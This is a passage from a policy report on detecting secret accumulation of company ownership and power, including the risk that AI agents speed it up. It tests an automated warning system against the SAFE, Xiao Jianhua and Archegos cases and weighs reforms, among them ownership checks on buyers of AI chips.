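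Defenders point to how reports are used after they are filed. In 94 federal court districts, the IRS leads or joins teams that read reports and assign leads. These teams seized assets worth $385.4 million in three years. In FinCEN's survey of about 1,400 users, 90% said the data helped to identify new leads, though FinCEN warns that a low response rate may make the survey less useful. Neither side can settle the argument, because law enforcement agencies usually don't record whether a report was useful, according to MeriTalk's summary of findings by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor.

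Prosecutors in Germany sent back 41,743 notices on the outcome of cases in 2025, about 96% of them for cases that had been dropped. The German unit replies that investigators often use its intelligence to pursue the underlying crime instead. That may be true, but PayTechLaw notes that the unit published no solid data to support it.

The alarm can also fail when reports have been filed. In what PayTechLaw calls one of Germany's largest credit card frauds, criminals took more than €300 million over several years while several hundred suspicious activity reports accumulated. In another German case, investigators of call centre fraud used 110 reports to identify 35 more people and 10 shell companies. The outcomes presumably differed partly because of whether anyone read the reports together.

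People who set up companies for others file few reports. In Britain, trust or company service providers filed 176 of the 866,616 reports. In Germany, businesses outside the financial sector filed 2.4%, according to *Umgang mit Geldwäscheverdachtsmeldungen* (2026), a position paper from Genossenschaftsverband Bayern, a Bavarian association of cooperatives. The Egmont Group, the international network of financial intelligence units, says in its *Horizontal Analysis of IO2 and IO6* (2026) that reports from outside finance are often poor or defensive (filed mainly to protect the business).

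AI could make the volume worse. In a Thomson Reuters interview about AI agents that write these reports, Richards guaranteed that there will be more of them and "not necessarily better". Several hundred thousand more reports would not help officials notice Olsen if her companies' accounts look normal.

### Lead time

An accurate warning is useless if it comes too late. Where companies must report a change of owner, the deadlines are fairly short, at 14 days in Britain and, from July 2027, 28 days in the EU. American banks now have fewer chances to notice a new owner. According to GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026), since February 2026 they have not had to identify and verify a company's owners each time it opens another account.

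AI agents can form companies in far less time than these deadlines allow. Meow's *Stripe Atlas Alternatives in 2026* (2026) advertises a service that lets an agent form a simple Delaware company and open its bank account in under 15 minutes. Meow's announcement, *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026), offers each agent a company of its own. A competing service from doola (2026) covers all 50 states. At 15 minutes each, one agent working around the clock could form 96 companies a day. These are sellers' claims, and identity checks slow the process. Naïve, the platform that uses doola's service, checks the customer first.

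New companies have no power, however, so the speed of buying existing ones matters more. There is no good evidence of how quickly AI could buy companies. It could shorten the search and the paperwork, but the owner of a haulage company, for example, would still have to be willing to sell.

As a rough model, suppose the alarm goes off when Olsen has 15 connected companies, and that 60 would be too many to deal with. Officials need one month for the last filing to arrive, one for the next run of the software, two to review the flags, and fifteen to investigate, which is how long the CMA's Microsoft and OpenAI inquiry lasted. That makes 19 months. At last year's pace of 1.5 companies a month, Olsen would need 30 months to go from 15 to 60, leaving officials 11 months to spare. If AI let her buy five a month, she would need nine months, and the officials' decision would come ten months too late.

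Halving the EU's filing deadline would save only two weeks. Cutting the investigation from fifteen months to three would bring the total down to seven months, just in time for the faster Olsen.

Officials can move quickly when the law makes someone ask first. A British business that finds a transaction suspicious can ask the National Crime Agency for consent before going ahead. The agency received 57,666 such requests in the year to March 2025 and took an average of 2.8 days to decide, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026). Each decision concerns one payment, which is much simpler to assess than forty companies. But investment screening uses the same principle, since the buyer of a sensitive company has to wait for an answer.

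Ownership chains that cross borders take longer to trace. OCCRP's *Europol Urges EU Financial Agencies to Enhance Money Laundering Investigations* reports that in 2017 the head of Europol, the EU's police agency, complained that the authorities were "simply too slow" for money that moves almost instantly. In July 2026 the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA (2026), finished common formats for exchanges between national financial intelligence units. Some of the requirements start in July 2027 and the more technical ones in July 2028, according to Plenitude Consulting's *AMLA Finalises FIU Cooperation and EPPO Reporting Standards* (2026).

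The figure of 60 companies is arbitrary. A court could order Olsen to sell her hauliers years after she bought them, unless by then she could stop the courts or the officials from acting. Nobody knows how many companies she would need to do that.

### Who receives the warning

The international standard leaves each country to decide which authorities get ownership information and what they do with it. *For Whose Benefit?*, by Keatinge and Moiseienko, draws on 43 interviews with officials, lawyers, journalists and others, and finds that some countries, especially offshore centres, are tempted to do no more than answer foreign requests. It recommends that authorities search their data for anomalies, and search it again when news stories or new criminal methods suggest something to look for. A warning system would need an office that does this.

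A financial intelligence unit is the obvious candidate to answer the alarm because it already has analysts, suspicious activity reports and, in the EU, direct access to the registers. However, it mostly passes cases to others. It can sometimes stop a payment, as the German unit did in 106 cases in 2025, but it can do little about a lawful shareholding. Europol is similarly limited because it has no investigative powers and relies on national authorities to turn intelligence into cases, as Transparency International EU's *EU institutional framework for fighting corruption* (2025) explains.

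Competition authorities have the most expertise in material influence. The CMA can also investigate a whole market and order a company to sell businesses even if nobody has broken the law. But it works on one market at a time, and Olsen has small shares of many markets.

Investment screening is probably the best fit, at least in Britain, because its officials already judge lawful purchases by the danger they pose. They can also generally reopen a purchase up to five years later. They would still have to show a risk to national security, which is hard when the companies bought are hauliers or shops.

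The office also needs permission to search for people whom nobody suspects. FinCEN, which runs the American ownership database, reviews a sample of users' searches every month for signs of misuse, which GAO says include excessive searches and inadequate justifications. These reviews protect ordinary owners from snooping, but searching the whole database for people like Olsen would look like misuse. In April 2026, 28 of FinCEN's own staff and contractors could use the database for strategic analysis, research and similar work, and they were probably the closest thing the country had to an early-warning team.

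Other agencies were losing interest. GAO found that searches by the six federal agencies in the pilot scheme fell sharply in October 2024 and generally stayed low. The tax investigators ended their access in July 2025, and the FBI's expired in February 2026.

### What officials can do about lawful holdings

If Olsen has hidden 35 companies behind nominees, officials in many countries can demand corrections and prosecute, because false declarations are an offence there. Corrected declarations would also solve much of the problem, because her number of hidden organisations, H, would fall to zero. She would still control forty companies, but her rivals, the press and the competition authority would know that she did.

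Forty stakes of 24% in her own name are a harder case. Each is lawful, and she has not lied. An official could ask her to explain, but she could decline. The official could tell the competition authority or a minister, but privacy law might stop the official from warning the forty companies. Without the power to make people list everything they own or influence, the alarm would produce little more than a well-founded worry.

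Some people would say this is right, because the state should not investigate someone who has broken no law. That is a strong objection to forcing Olsen to sell, but a weaker one to asking her questions, especially if the office must first show a judge the results of both checks.

### If the office answers to the person it should catch

Forethought counts heads of state among the most likely plotters, and they often appoint the people running these offices. A president who was secretly buying up companies could get past the alarm by appointing someone who would close the file. Agencies can also lose a register lawfully, as happened when the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners.

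Sending each serious warning to more than one office would help if the offices are independent of each other. If two independent offices each had a 10% chance of being under the plotter's control, the chance that the plotter controlled both would be 1%. If the same minister appointed both heads, that chance could be close to 10%. A financial intelligence unit and a parliamentary auditor would be a better pair than two departments of one government. GAO already has to audit the American ownership database every year for seven years, but its task is to check how well FinCEN protects the data, not to count the warnings that officials ignored.

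Another safeguard is a log of every flag and the reason for closing it, which staff cannot alter and the auditor can read. The log would have to cover searches too, because a plotter could also use the system. A president could search it for newspaper owners and opposition donors with hidden holdings, and could use the thousand false flags as a list of people to harass. In a country with weak courts, that danger may well outweigh the benefit of the alarm.

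More recipients also mean more leaks. In 2020 journalists published the FinCEN Files, a leak of American suspicious activity reports. The files showed how more than $2 trillion in suspicious transactions had flowed through banks in the United States, according to ICIJ's *Money laundering criminals are adapting to new technology faster than authorities*. That leak exposed a failure that officials had not, but if a list of a thousand flags from this alarm leaked, it would name about a thousand innocent people.

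Anyone can download Britain's ownership register and run a search like the official one, so an official who buried a warning about a British holding could not stop a journalist from finding it. But the journalist would have no access to bank payments, and so no easy way to identify the real owners behind nominees.

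## Testing the method on three past accumulations

No one has published a test of an alarm like this, so this section examines whether it would have caught three past accumulations before they came to light. The cases, none of which depended on AI, are a Chinese state agency's holdings in Europe, a financier's hidden control of Chinese banks, and an American investment firm's secret positions in listed companies.

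Only the case of the financier, Xiao Jianhua, closely fits what the method is meant to detect, which is one person or group secretly gaining influence over organisations in several sectors. The Chinese agency may have hidden its holdings from the public more than from officials, and the investment firm had no voting rights in most of what it bought. The other two cases are still useful because a buyer who did want control could use the same techniques.

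### China's foreign exchange agency in Europe

The State Administration of Foreign Exchange (SAFE) manages China's foreign reserves under the direction of the central bank. In July 2026, Gercama, Stocks and Baquero mapped SAFE's European holdings for OCCRP in *A Police HQ, Wind Farms, and Natural Gas*, with help from newspapers in several countries. They linked 28 Luxembourg companies to SAFE. Over 14 years, these companies had acquired stakes in dozens of assets in eight countries. Seven companies in the British Virgin Islands owned the 28, or had until recently.

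The reported stakes range from a token holding to half of a company:

| Asset | SAFE's indirect stake |
|---|---|
| Company that owns part of a grand hotel in Amsterdam | 50% |
| Three wind farms in Wales and the Scottish Highlands | 49% |
| Spanish company that owns Madrid's gas distributor, Madrileña Red de Gas | 33.75% |
| Ferry service to the Isle of Wight | About 10.6% |
| French rural fibre-optic company | About 1% |

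The agency also controls nine Polish companies that hold the land under nine logistics centres, which Amazon and others use. It has a share of the Brussels building that houses the federal police headquarters.

None of this appears to be illegal, and investors from many countries use similar structures to save tax. Mario Esteban, who teaches East Asian studies in Madrid, told the reporters that some of these investments bring real value to Spain and warned against "demonizing all investment that comes from China". Engin Eroğlu, a German member of the European Parliament, said hidden ownership of strategic infrastructure could pose a massive risk. The reporters describe no case of SAFE misusing a stake. A 49% stake in a wind farm probably gives SAFE significant power, but a 1% stake in a cable company does not.

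The investigation began when the Belgian newspaper De Tijd found three Luxembourg companies behind some Belgian assets, including the stake in the police building, and traced them to SAFE. Reporters then listed the three companies' shareholders and directors and found them in the same positions at 28 companies. Most of these shared one address, in a building that also houses offices of the Bank of China and the French bank BNP Paribas. The reporters learned from annual reports and stock exchange listings in Luxembourg and Britain that the British Virgin Islands companies were either SAFE's nominees or under its control.

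The British Virgin Islands' new ownership register did not help, because companies majority-owned by a foreign government don't have to file. When the reporters asked for the owners of the SAFE companies, they got an error message. Alex Cobham, the head of Tax Justice Network, told them that the EU court's 2022 ruling had made such structures harder to uncover. That is probably true in general, but open registers in the EU would have helped less here than he implies. Those registers list natural persons, so an honest declaration would probably have named some managers and left out SAFE, which is a state agency.

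The control calculation would have been difficult too. A British Virgin Islands company, three layers of Luxembourg companies and two Spanish companies stand between SAFE and the Madrid gas company, making seven links. If the chance of having each link were 90%, the figure used for Tarn, the chance of having all seven would be 48%. The real chance was lower because no register held the top link.

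Some of the network had been public for years. In March 2015, SWFI's trade report *China's SAFE, ADIA, CPPIB and Others Bid for Madrilena Red de Gas* (2015) named SAFE as a bidder for the gas company. A month later the seller, Morgan Stanley (2015), announced that the winning group included Gingko Tree Investment, and Madrileña Red de Gas listed Gingko among its owners in its annual report. By October, 50SkyShades' *Chinese fund poised to enter bidding war for London City Airport* (2015) described Gingko as a little-known London fund that invested for SAFE. Gingko owned 40% of a student housing company and had bought into a Leicester shopping park the year before.

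A careful reader of the trade press in 2015 could have connected SAFE to a Spanish gas network and to property in Britain. Nobody published the wider pattern for another 11 years, and most of the 28 Luxembourg companies had never been publicly linked to SAFE before then.

A search of Luxembourg's company register for groups with the same directors, shareholders and address would probably have found the cluster sooner. The alarm threshold in the earlier model was 15 connected companies. If the agency added its 28 companies at an even pace of two a year, it would have reached that threshold around the start of 2020, about six years before the journalists published. This is the most encouraging of the three results.

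However, Luxembourg hosts many investment funds, and their holding companies also share directors and addresses. An official would have seen the SAFE cluster in a long list of similar ones, without SAFE's name on it. De Tijd became curious because of a police headquarters. The official would have needed another reason to open the annual reports, such as a rule that puts clusters with untraceable owners at the top of the list.

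### Xiao Jianhua's Tomorrow Group

Xiao Jianhua sold personal computers in Beijing in the early 1990s. *Five Things to Know About the Dismantling of Xiao Jianhua's Tomorrow Holding* (2020), by the Chinese financial news outlet Caixin, dates the founding of his conglomerate, also known as Tomorrow Group, to 1999. A Caixin profile of Xiao traces its origins to the takeover of three listed companies in 1998. The group later owned banking, securities, insurance, coal and property businesses. China's central bank put the group's financial assets at 3 trillion yuan, or about $431 billion, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's central bank declares Baoshang Bank bankrupt*.

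Very little of this was in Xiao's name. The Wire China's *Xiao Jianhua's Lost Empire* (2022) found few direct investments in company ownership records. Many important shareholders were his relatives or close associates, and the group held majority stakes through shell companies and indirect investments.

Caixin's *Conglomerate Holds Hidden Stake in Bank That Abandoned Listing* (March 2018), for example, reported that the group owned about 25.75% of Harbin Bank through five related companies. Their stakes averaged just over 5%, so each company would have looked like a modest investor. Combined, the stakes would just have passed a 25% threshold and amounted to what Caixin called a controlling stake.

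The group's best-known bank was Baoshang, in the Inner Mongolian city of Baotou. Between 2005 and 2019 the group took 156 billion yuan out of it through 347 loans to 209 shell companies, according to finews.asia's *PBoC Magazine Details Baoshang Bank's Collapse*, which summarises an article by Zhou Xuedong, the official who led the government's takeover of the bank. All the loans went bad. Pekingnology's *How Tomorrow Group's Baoshang Bank Failed* quotes the central bank's description of Baoshang as the group's "ATM". When regulators took over the bank in May 2019, the first such takeover in 20 years, borrowing costs between banks jumped, and the central bank had to inject up to 200 billion yuan.

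On paper, Baoshang looked normal. Zhou (2020), in *Poor Corporate Governance Creates Risks at Banks Like Baoshang*, considers the gap between the appearance and the spirit of the bank's governance its most striking feature. Ling (2020), in *Corporate Governance Is No Substitute for Effective Supervision Over Banks*, explains that regulators were not more worried because they believed nobody could control a bank with a small stake. They therefore wanted banks to have many shareholders and let industrial groups invest. They also thought vetting senior executives would be enough. Shareholders got round the first safeguard, dispersed ownership, by hiding behind shell companies.

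Regulators correctly judged that each small stake gave no control, but they didn't check whether the shareholders were connected, a mistake that a threshold encourages.

Journalists connected the companies first. The Wire China reports that Chinese media were saying in 2013 that Xiao controlled as many as nine listed companies and 17 banks, and The New York Times published a profile in 2014. That is up to 26 organisations, above the 15 that would set off the alarm. But according to Caixin's *Chinese Government Takes Over Fallen Tycoon's Bank* (2019), a corruption investigation into Xiao reportedly began two years before the 2019 Baoshang takeover, so in 2017. If the Baoshang loans were spread evenly over the years, roughly 40% of the money, or more than 60 billion yuan, was lent after the 2013 reports.

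An alarm that only repeated newspaper reports would have mattered only if officials were more willing to act on it than on the reports. Ling's explanation suggests they might have been, since a list showing who holds small stakes could persuade an official who believes such stakes are harmless. Regulators may also have been reluctant to take on such a rich man, but that is a guess.

Before 2013, sorting a shareholder register by owner would have missed most of the group, because Xiao's name hardly appeared there. Finding his relatives would have required family records, which company registers don't hold, and no official record lists a person's close associates. A search for shared directors, addresses or phone numbers might have linked the shell companies, if they shared these as the British mini umbrella companies did, but there is no published analysis of whether they did.

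The bank's own loan records look more promising. A supervisor could have searched for links between the companies that owned Baoshang and the companies that borrowed from it. Ordinary shareholders have little reason to be connected to dozens of borrowers, and with 209 borrowers in one group, some of the links would probably have been poorly hidden. This check is also less intrusive than searching the public's bank payments, because a banking supervisor can normally ask for the loan book without suspecting anyone.

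Permission rules did reveal something. Harbin Bank gave up its plan to list on a mainland exchange after regulators asked questions about its shareholders.

Once the authorities decided to act, they moved fairly fast. By June 2019 the regulator was reporting that the group had shrunk, according to South China Morning Post's *Financier Xiao Jianhua has shed his stakes in more than 10 banks*. Caproasia's *China Merchants Bank Reported to be Taking Over Affiliate* reports that regulators seized nine of the group's affiliates in July 2020 and that a court later sentenced Xiao to 13 years in prison.

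The regulator also began to name offenders. *公开重大违法违规股东名单有利于改善银行公司治理* (2020), a commentary by the credit rating agency S&P Global (China) Ratings, describes the regulator's first public list of 38 shareholders who had seriously broken the rules at banks and insurers. Many were current or former shareholders of Baoshang and other small regional banks, and their offences included supplying false documents. The agency estimated that the banks involved held only 0.6% of the banking system's assets. A list like this takes little work to produce and would be a good starting point for a search, since anyone who shares a director or an address with a known offender is worth checking.

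### Archegos and its swaps

Archegos Capital Management was a family office, a firm that invests one family's money. It invested the money of its founder, Bill Hwang, and collapsed in March 2021. A year later the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, sued the firm, Hwang and three colleagues. Most of what follows comes from the SEC's *Complaint* (2022), which sets out allegations, but Fortune's *Billionaire hedge funder sipped a drink as he was found criminally responsible* (2024) reports that Hwang was convicted in a separate criminal trial.

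When Archegos got close to owning 5% of a listed company's shares, the level at which American law would have made it disclose its stake, it stopped buying shares and bought total return swaps from banks instead. Under such a swap, the bank pays the client if the share price rises and the client pays the bank if it falls. The bank buys the shares to protect itself against price changes. Archegos therefore got the gains and losses of a shareholder, while the bank was listed as the owner. Archegos's chief risk officer circulated a daily report to make sure that its holding of ordinary shares in any company never passed 5%.

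Archegos spread the swaps over about a dozen banks. Each bank saw only its own deals and relied on Archegos for information about the rest. The firm's total exposure grew from $10.2 billion at the end of March 2020 to $54 billion the following January, and passed $160 billion on 22 March 2021. By then its shares and swaps together were equivalent to more than 70% of the Chinese company GSX Techedu, by its own estimate of the shares available, and more than half of the American broadcaster ViacomCBS.

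On 18 February 2021 an employee at one of the banks, worried about the size of Archegos's GSX exposure there, asked Archegos's head trader, William Tomita, about its positions elsewhere. Tomita replied that Archegos was not a disclosed holder of GSX. The employee pointed out that this left out swaps, and that the disclosed holders were mostly banks, which would be buying shares to cover swaps. The employee thought Archegos might have almost 20% of the company, when it actually had about 59%. Tomita attributed the banks' holdings to other firms' swaps, and the bank agreed to let Archegos buy more.

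A computer could apply the employee's reasoning by adding up how much of each listed company is held by banks that deal in swaps, then flagging companies where the total is unusually high. GSX would surely have stood out. But the search would not have identified Archegos, and banks hold shares for many other reasons.

Disclosure might also have come too late. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Adopts Final Rules to Amend Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rules* (2023), large holders who use the short disclosure form, for investors not seeking control, must report a material change within 45 days of the end of the quarter. Even under that deadline, which was introduced after Archegos collapsed, changes from early 2021 might not have appeared until mid-May. Archegos collapsed in less than a week at the end of March. ViacomCBS shares, which had reached $100 on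 22 March, closed at $41.71 a month later.

Banks could not rely on the firm's own answers in place of records. Archegos staff routinely told them that its largest position was 35% of its capital, but in October 2020 its two largest were 80% and 70%. An official who had no other evidence and asked Olsen to explain herself would face the same problem.

Swaps of this kind don't carry votes, and the SEC accused Hwang of pushing up share prices, not of trying to run the companies. In September 2025 a US appeals court ruled that Archegos had not been an insider of the companies it bet on, according to Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley, Goldman Prevail in Archegos-Tied Claims Appeal* (2025). *Second Circuit Limits Insider Trading Liability for Prime Brokers*, a note by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reads the decision as confirming that a large swap position does not by itself make someone an insider.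 Archegos may therefore have had no hidden organisations, as the warning system defines them. But somebody who wanted control could build a position through swaps and then ask the banks to sell them the shares, which the banks would no longer need once the swaps ended.

### What has changed since Archegos

American regulators have closed part of the gap. In June 2023 the SEC adopted a rule against fraud and manipulation in these swaps, and that October it shortened the deadlines for disclosing stakes above 5% (SEC, 2023). The financial research group CSFME notes that firms must now report swap transactions, which they did not have to do when Archegos was trading.

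The SEC had also proposed treating some holders of cash-settled derivatives, contracts that pay out in money instead of shares, as beneficial owners of the shares. After objections, it dropped the idea and in 2023 issued guidance on when existing rules might already cover them. That guidance leaves out security-based swaps, the kind of derivative Archegos used, which similar SEC guidance had covered in 2011. *More on Section 13(d) Reform* (2023) adds that people who file the full disclosure form must now list their derivatives on it. This requirement would not have caught Archegos, which stayed under 5% so that it would never have to file.

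*A Global Deregulation Agenda* (2025), from CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, summarises a stronger proposal, Rule 10B-1. The rule would have required anyone whose equity swaps passed 5% of a company's shares or $300 million, or $150 million for some volatile shares, to report publicly within one business day. Supporters argued that regulators and banks should not be surprised by positions large enough to move prices. Opponents expected many reports about harmless hedges and worried that rivals would trade against anyone who had to reveal a strategy. They also pointed out that the SEC already receives swap data from repositories, which are databases of trades, though CFA Institute notes that these are considered imperfect for working out overall positions. Some wanted confidential reports to the regulator instead.

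The SEC proposed the rule in February 2022, reopened it for comment in June 2023 and dropped it two years later. The SEC's *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions* (2025) gives no reason except that the agency no longer intends to adopt it. CFA Institute thinks an Archegos-sized gap is still possible.

According to the SEC, Archegos had exposure to 49.3 million ViacomCBS shares on 1 July 2020, worth $1.2 billion. It kept its ordinary shares below 5% of the company, which was fewer than 29 million, so at least 20 million must have been swaps, worth about $500 million. That was well over the rule's $300 million limit, so Archegos would have had to report the swaps almost nine months before it collapsed. Other positions would probably have passed the limit at about the same time, and the reports would have shown one firm building several large stakes at once.

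This assumes that Archegos would have obeyed. Its chief financial officer signed confirmations telling one bank that Archegos's holdings, including swaps, were below 5% of the company concerned, and a number of these were false. Reports from the banks would be harder to fake, because each bank knows what it has sold. Confidential reports that let one regulator add up all the banks' positions would give about as much early warning as public ones, and would answer the complaint about rivals.

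### What an automated search would probably have found

| Case | Visible trace | Missing record | Delay | Likely result of an automated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE in Europe | Shared directors, shareholders and address in Luxembourg; press reports of single deals | Who owned the British Virgin Islands companies | 14 years from the first purchases to the full map, and 11 from the first press reports | A cluster of companies around 2020, without SAFE's name and among many innocent ones |
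| Tomorrow Group | Shareholding companies in the names of relatives and associates; loans to 209 shell companies | Xiao's link to those companies | 15 years from the first takeovers to the 2013 press reports, then 6 more to the Baoshang takeover | Little from a search by name; probably parts of the group from comparing the bank's owners with its borrowers |
| Archegos | Banks as the main disclosed holders of a few companies | Swap positions added up across a dozen banks | About a year from the start of rapid growth to the collapse | Nothing from ownership registers; a clear result by July 2020 from complete swap reports |

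Searching only beneficial ownership registers would have worked badly in all three cases. The SAFE companies led to an agency, Xiao used other people's names, and Archegos mostly didn't own the shares. The useful clues came from directors, addresses, annual reports, loan books and swap contracts. A government building this system should probably first pay to join ownership records to those sources, even if it has to cover fewer companies.

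Two of the three accumulations also drew warnings that had no effect. Newspapers had described Xiao's empire six years before the takeover, and the bank employee had raised the right concern five weeks before Archegos collapsed. Better software would have produced more warnings like these, but they would have helped only if they reached someone who could check the answers and refuse to be put off.

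The Archegos and Xiao cases also count against the argument that AI would make hidden accumulation much easier by removing the people who might talk. Archegos had a small staff, with one man making every investment decision, and kept its secret from a dozen banks. Xiao relied on relatives, associates and the nominal owners of many companies, and still kept control for years after newspapers had reported it. Human helpers did little to stop either of them. AI might still let someone run more companies or buy them faster, but these two cases suggest that loyal or well-paid people can keep secrets for long enough to build up hidden holdings.

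### The cases nobody found

The test is too easy because all three accumulations were eventually discovered, partly through clues that the method looks for, such as the shared address in Luxembourg. An accumulation without such clues is less likely to trigger a warning, but it is also less likely to be discovered and therefore to be included in the test.

Suppose a country has had 100 hidden accumulations, 40 by careless people and 60 by careful people. Journalists and police eventually find 30 of the careless cases and 3 of the careful ones. Suppose also that the alarm would catch 90% of the careless cases and 10% of the careful ones, whether or not anyone else finds them. In a test on the 33 known cases, it would catch about 83%. Across all 100, it would catch 36 careless cases and 6 careful ones, or 42%.

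Financial collapse also affects which cases become known. Archegos had borrowed so heavily that a fall in a few share prices destroyed it, and the collapse exposed its positions. Olsen's companies are sound and well run, so she might never have a crisis that prompts anyone to investigate. Journalists can find an accumulation without a crisis, as they did with SAFE and, years before the Baoshang takeover, with Xiao. But the SAFE investigation grew out of one newspaper's lead about a few Belgian assets, and nobody can count on a lead like that.

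The method also benefits from hindsight. Now that reporters have shown that 28 companies belong to SAFE, their common address looks like an obvious clue. Nobody has counted how many other groups in Luxembourg would have looked just as suspicious in 2020, so the case provides some evidence about detection but none about false alarms. To measure false alarms, a researcher would have to run the search on a register as it stood in a past year, without knowing which groups mattered, and then investigate a random sample of the groups it flagged.

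Three cases would be too few to estimate the search's detection rate, even if they were a fair sample. If the search clearly found one of the three, a standard 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from about 1% to 91%, even wider than the range from the earlier guesses.

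## Choosing reforms

A reform helps this warning system only if it improves one of the five steps in the detection calculation: coverage, truthful naming, joining the records, flagging the pattern and acting on the flag.

Each reform also has to keep working once the people it targets respond to it. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, an American group that studies foreign interference, warned that rich people hiding their ownership would pay very good lawyers to search the American ownership rules for loopholes. Olsen would also hire lawyers to look for loopholes.

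### Small stakes and whole chains

Shareholder lists would fill the largest gap in coverage that the law itself creates, because they include stakes below the reporting threshold. British companies already file these lists, so Companies House would mainly have to turn the individual filings into data that other authorities can search. It could also ask for exact percentages instead of bands. Making the lists searchable would cost more in countries where each company keeps its own. Olsen could respond by putting each stake in a different nominee's name, but she would then have to find forty nominees.

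Knobel would go further and treat any company that claims to have no beneficial owner as high-risk, then identify and investigate all its shareholders. This makes sense for a company that has spread its shares around on purpose. But in Luxembourg about 40,000 of 124,045 companies had nobody above the threshold, which is too many to investigate. It would be more practical to start with companies whose small shareholders have an address or a lender in common.

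Lists are much more useful if each person on them has a personal code. Britain gives codes only to people who must verify their identity, which leaves out ordinary shareholders. A UK government fact sheet argues that checking more of them would add little, because every registered entity will already have a verified person linked to it. That is a fair argument about tracing fraudsters, but it leaves somebody like Olsen, who holds 24% of each of forty companies, without a code. Asking for a code from anyone who holds 5% or more would probably be a reasonable compromise.

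A lower reporting threshold limits how much influence a buyer can have without declaring it. In the earlier example, where every other shareholder holds 1%, a 24% stake decides the vote 31% of the time on the Shapley–Shubik index, a 14% stake 16% of the time, and a 9% stake 10% of the time. Cutting the threshold from 25% to 15% would roughly halve the influence that Olsen could buy in such a company without appearing on the ownership register.

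Open Ownership's *Guide to drafting effective legislation for beneficial ownership transparency* recommends ownership thresholds low enough to include everyone relevant, but warns that very low ones burden companies and fill the register with irrelevant information. For this reason, governments usually limit lower thresholds to sensitive sectors. These are unlikely to include haulage, so shareholder lists for all sectors are better for early warning than low thresholds for a few.

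Tracing ownership chains across borders requires cooperation, and countries have been slow to provide it. The World Bank's *Beneficial Ownership Registers* (2024) reports that more than 120 countries had promised a register but fewer than half had built one. It recommends a shared data format, so that one country's software can read another's records. At a meeting in London in November 2024, the British Overseas Territories without public registers promised access for people with a legitimate interest, with the "maximum possible degree of access and transparency", according to Transparency International UK. Even if most places cooperate, Olsen can move Quill to one that doesn't. An analyst should therefore treat a chain that ends in such a place as a reason to look harder.

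### Who buys the computing power

A government could also ask who owns the companies that buy large amounts of computing power. The United States has required a licence to export advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and several cases under these controls show what such a check would find.

In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people with smuggling Nvidia AI chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), they bought the chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never took part in a real estate deal. The indictment alleges that 400 chips reached China and that the group received more than $3.89 million from China.

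A year later, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported that at least two Californian customers of Nvidia had Chinese owners. Deutscher (2026) summarises the research, which the nonprofit C4ADS did for CBS, in *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners*. One of the companies C4ADS examined, RiCloud AI, belongs to a Shenzhen company. RiCloud had agreed to lease $120 million of servers to a Taiwanese whiskey company that made $609,000 in profit last year, so the lease would cost about 197 times that profit.

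The Wire China describes a Hong Kong buyer, Fortune Global, whose only owner on paper is Wang Lei. Court documents and other clues suggest that Shengda, a mainland logistics company, actually controls it. The two companies have no ownership link, but someone used a Shengda email address to register Fortune Global's website.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a third defendant, Shuwei Shao, to a case about servers diverted to China. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide orders for a firm called Megaspeed and for customers in China. The group allegedly passed American inspections by showing officials replica servers after the real ones had left. Prosecutors had charged the other two defendants in March, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment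 With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026).

| Buyer | What an accurate ownership filing would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | The two defendants who owned it | That it did no property business and received money from China |
| RiCloud AI | A parent company in Shenzhen, if the filing gives the whole chain | Whether its customer could afford the servers |
| Fortune Global | Wang Lei | Shengda's apparent control |
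| Shao's companies | Shao | The customers behind the orders |

An ownership check would have raised an obvious concern about only one of the four, RiCloud. For the other three, the useful evidence was about the buyer's business, money or customers. A good check would therefore also cover what the company does and where its money comes from. Open Ownership's *Using beneficial ownership data for national security* describes a precedent in investment screening, a Dutch bill that required investors to name their ultimate owners, explain the control structure and give the origin of their funds.

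Front companies are only part of the problem. Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for semiconductor technology that reached China illegally. Two established companies, Applied Materials and Cadence, accounted for about $347 million of that. Smaller seizures do involve small firms. In one investigation, a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty, and the authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

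The United States has already moved towards ownership checks. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, whether a data centre needs a licence can depend on where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule covers chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, but exempts buyers with an American parent if the exporter reports the sale.

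Exporters and data centres therefore have to establish who ultimately owns or controls a customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Three months earlier, the Treasury had permanently ended the requirement for American companies to report their owners, although those reports would have helped with these checks.

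The rule seems to have affected buyers. Deutscher cites a CNBC report that an unusually high number of Nvidia chips went on sale after the announcement, apparently because their owners had planned to use them in data centres serving Chinese customers.

These checks would mostly help against hidden accumulation by somebody trying to build or run very powerful AI in secret. Olsen's forty hauliers and shops would need little computing power. She could rent it in small amounts under forty names or run a freely available model on her own machines, so no order would be big enough to trigger a check.

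### Making false filings riskier

Getting companies to name their real owners is the hardest step to improve, because a willing nominee such as Adair passes an identity check. Closer supervision of the agents who do the checks would still deal with the careless ones. Companies House could cover two fifths of the delegated checks on foreign-based owners by re-examining the work of the riskiest tenth of agents.

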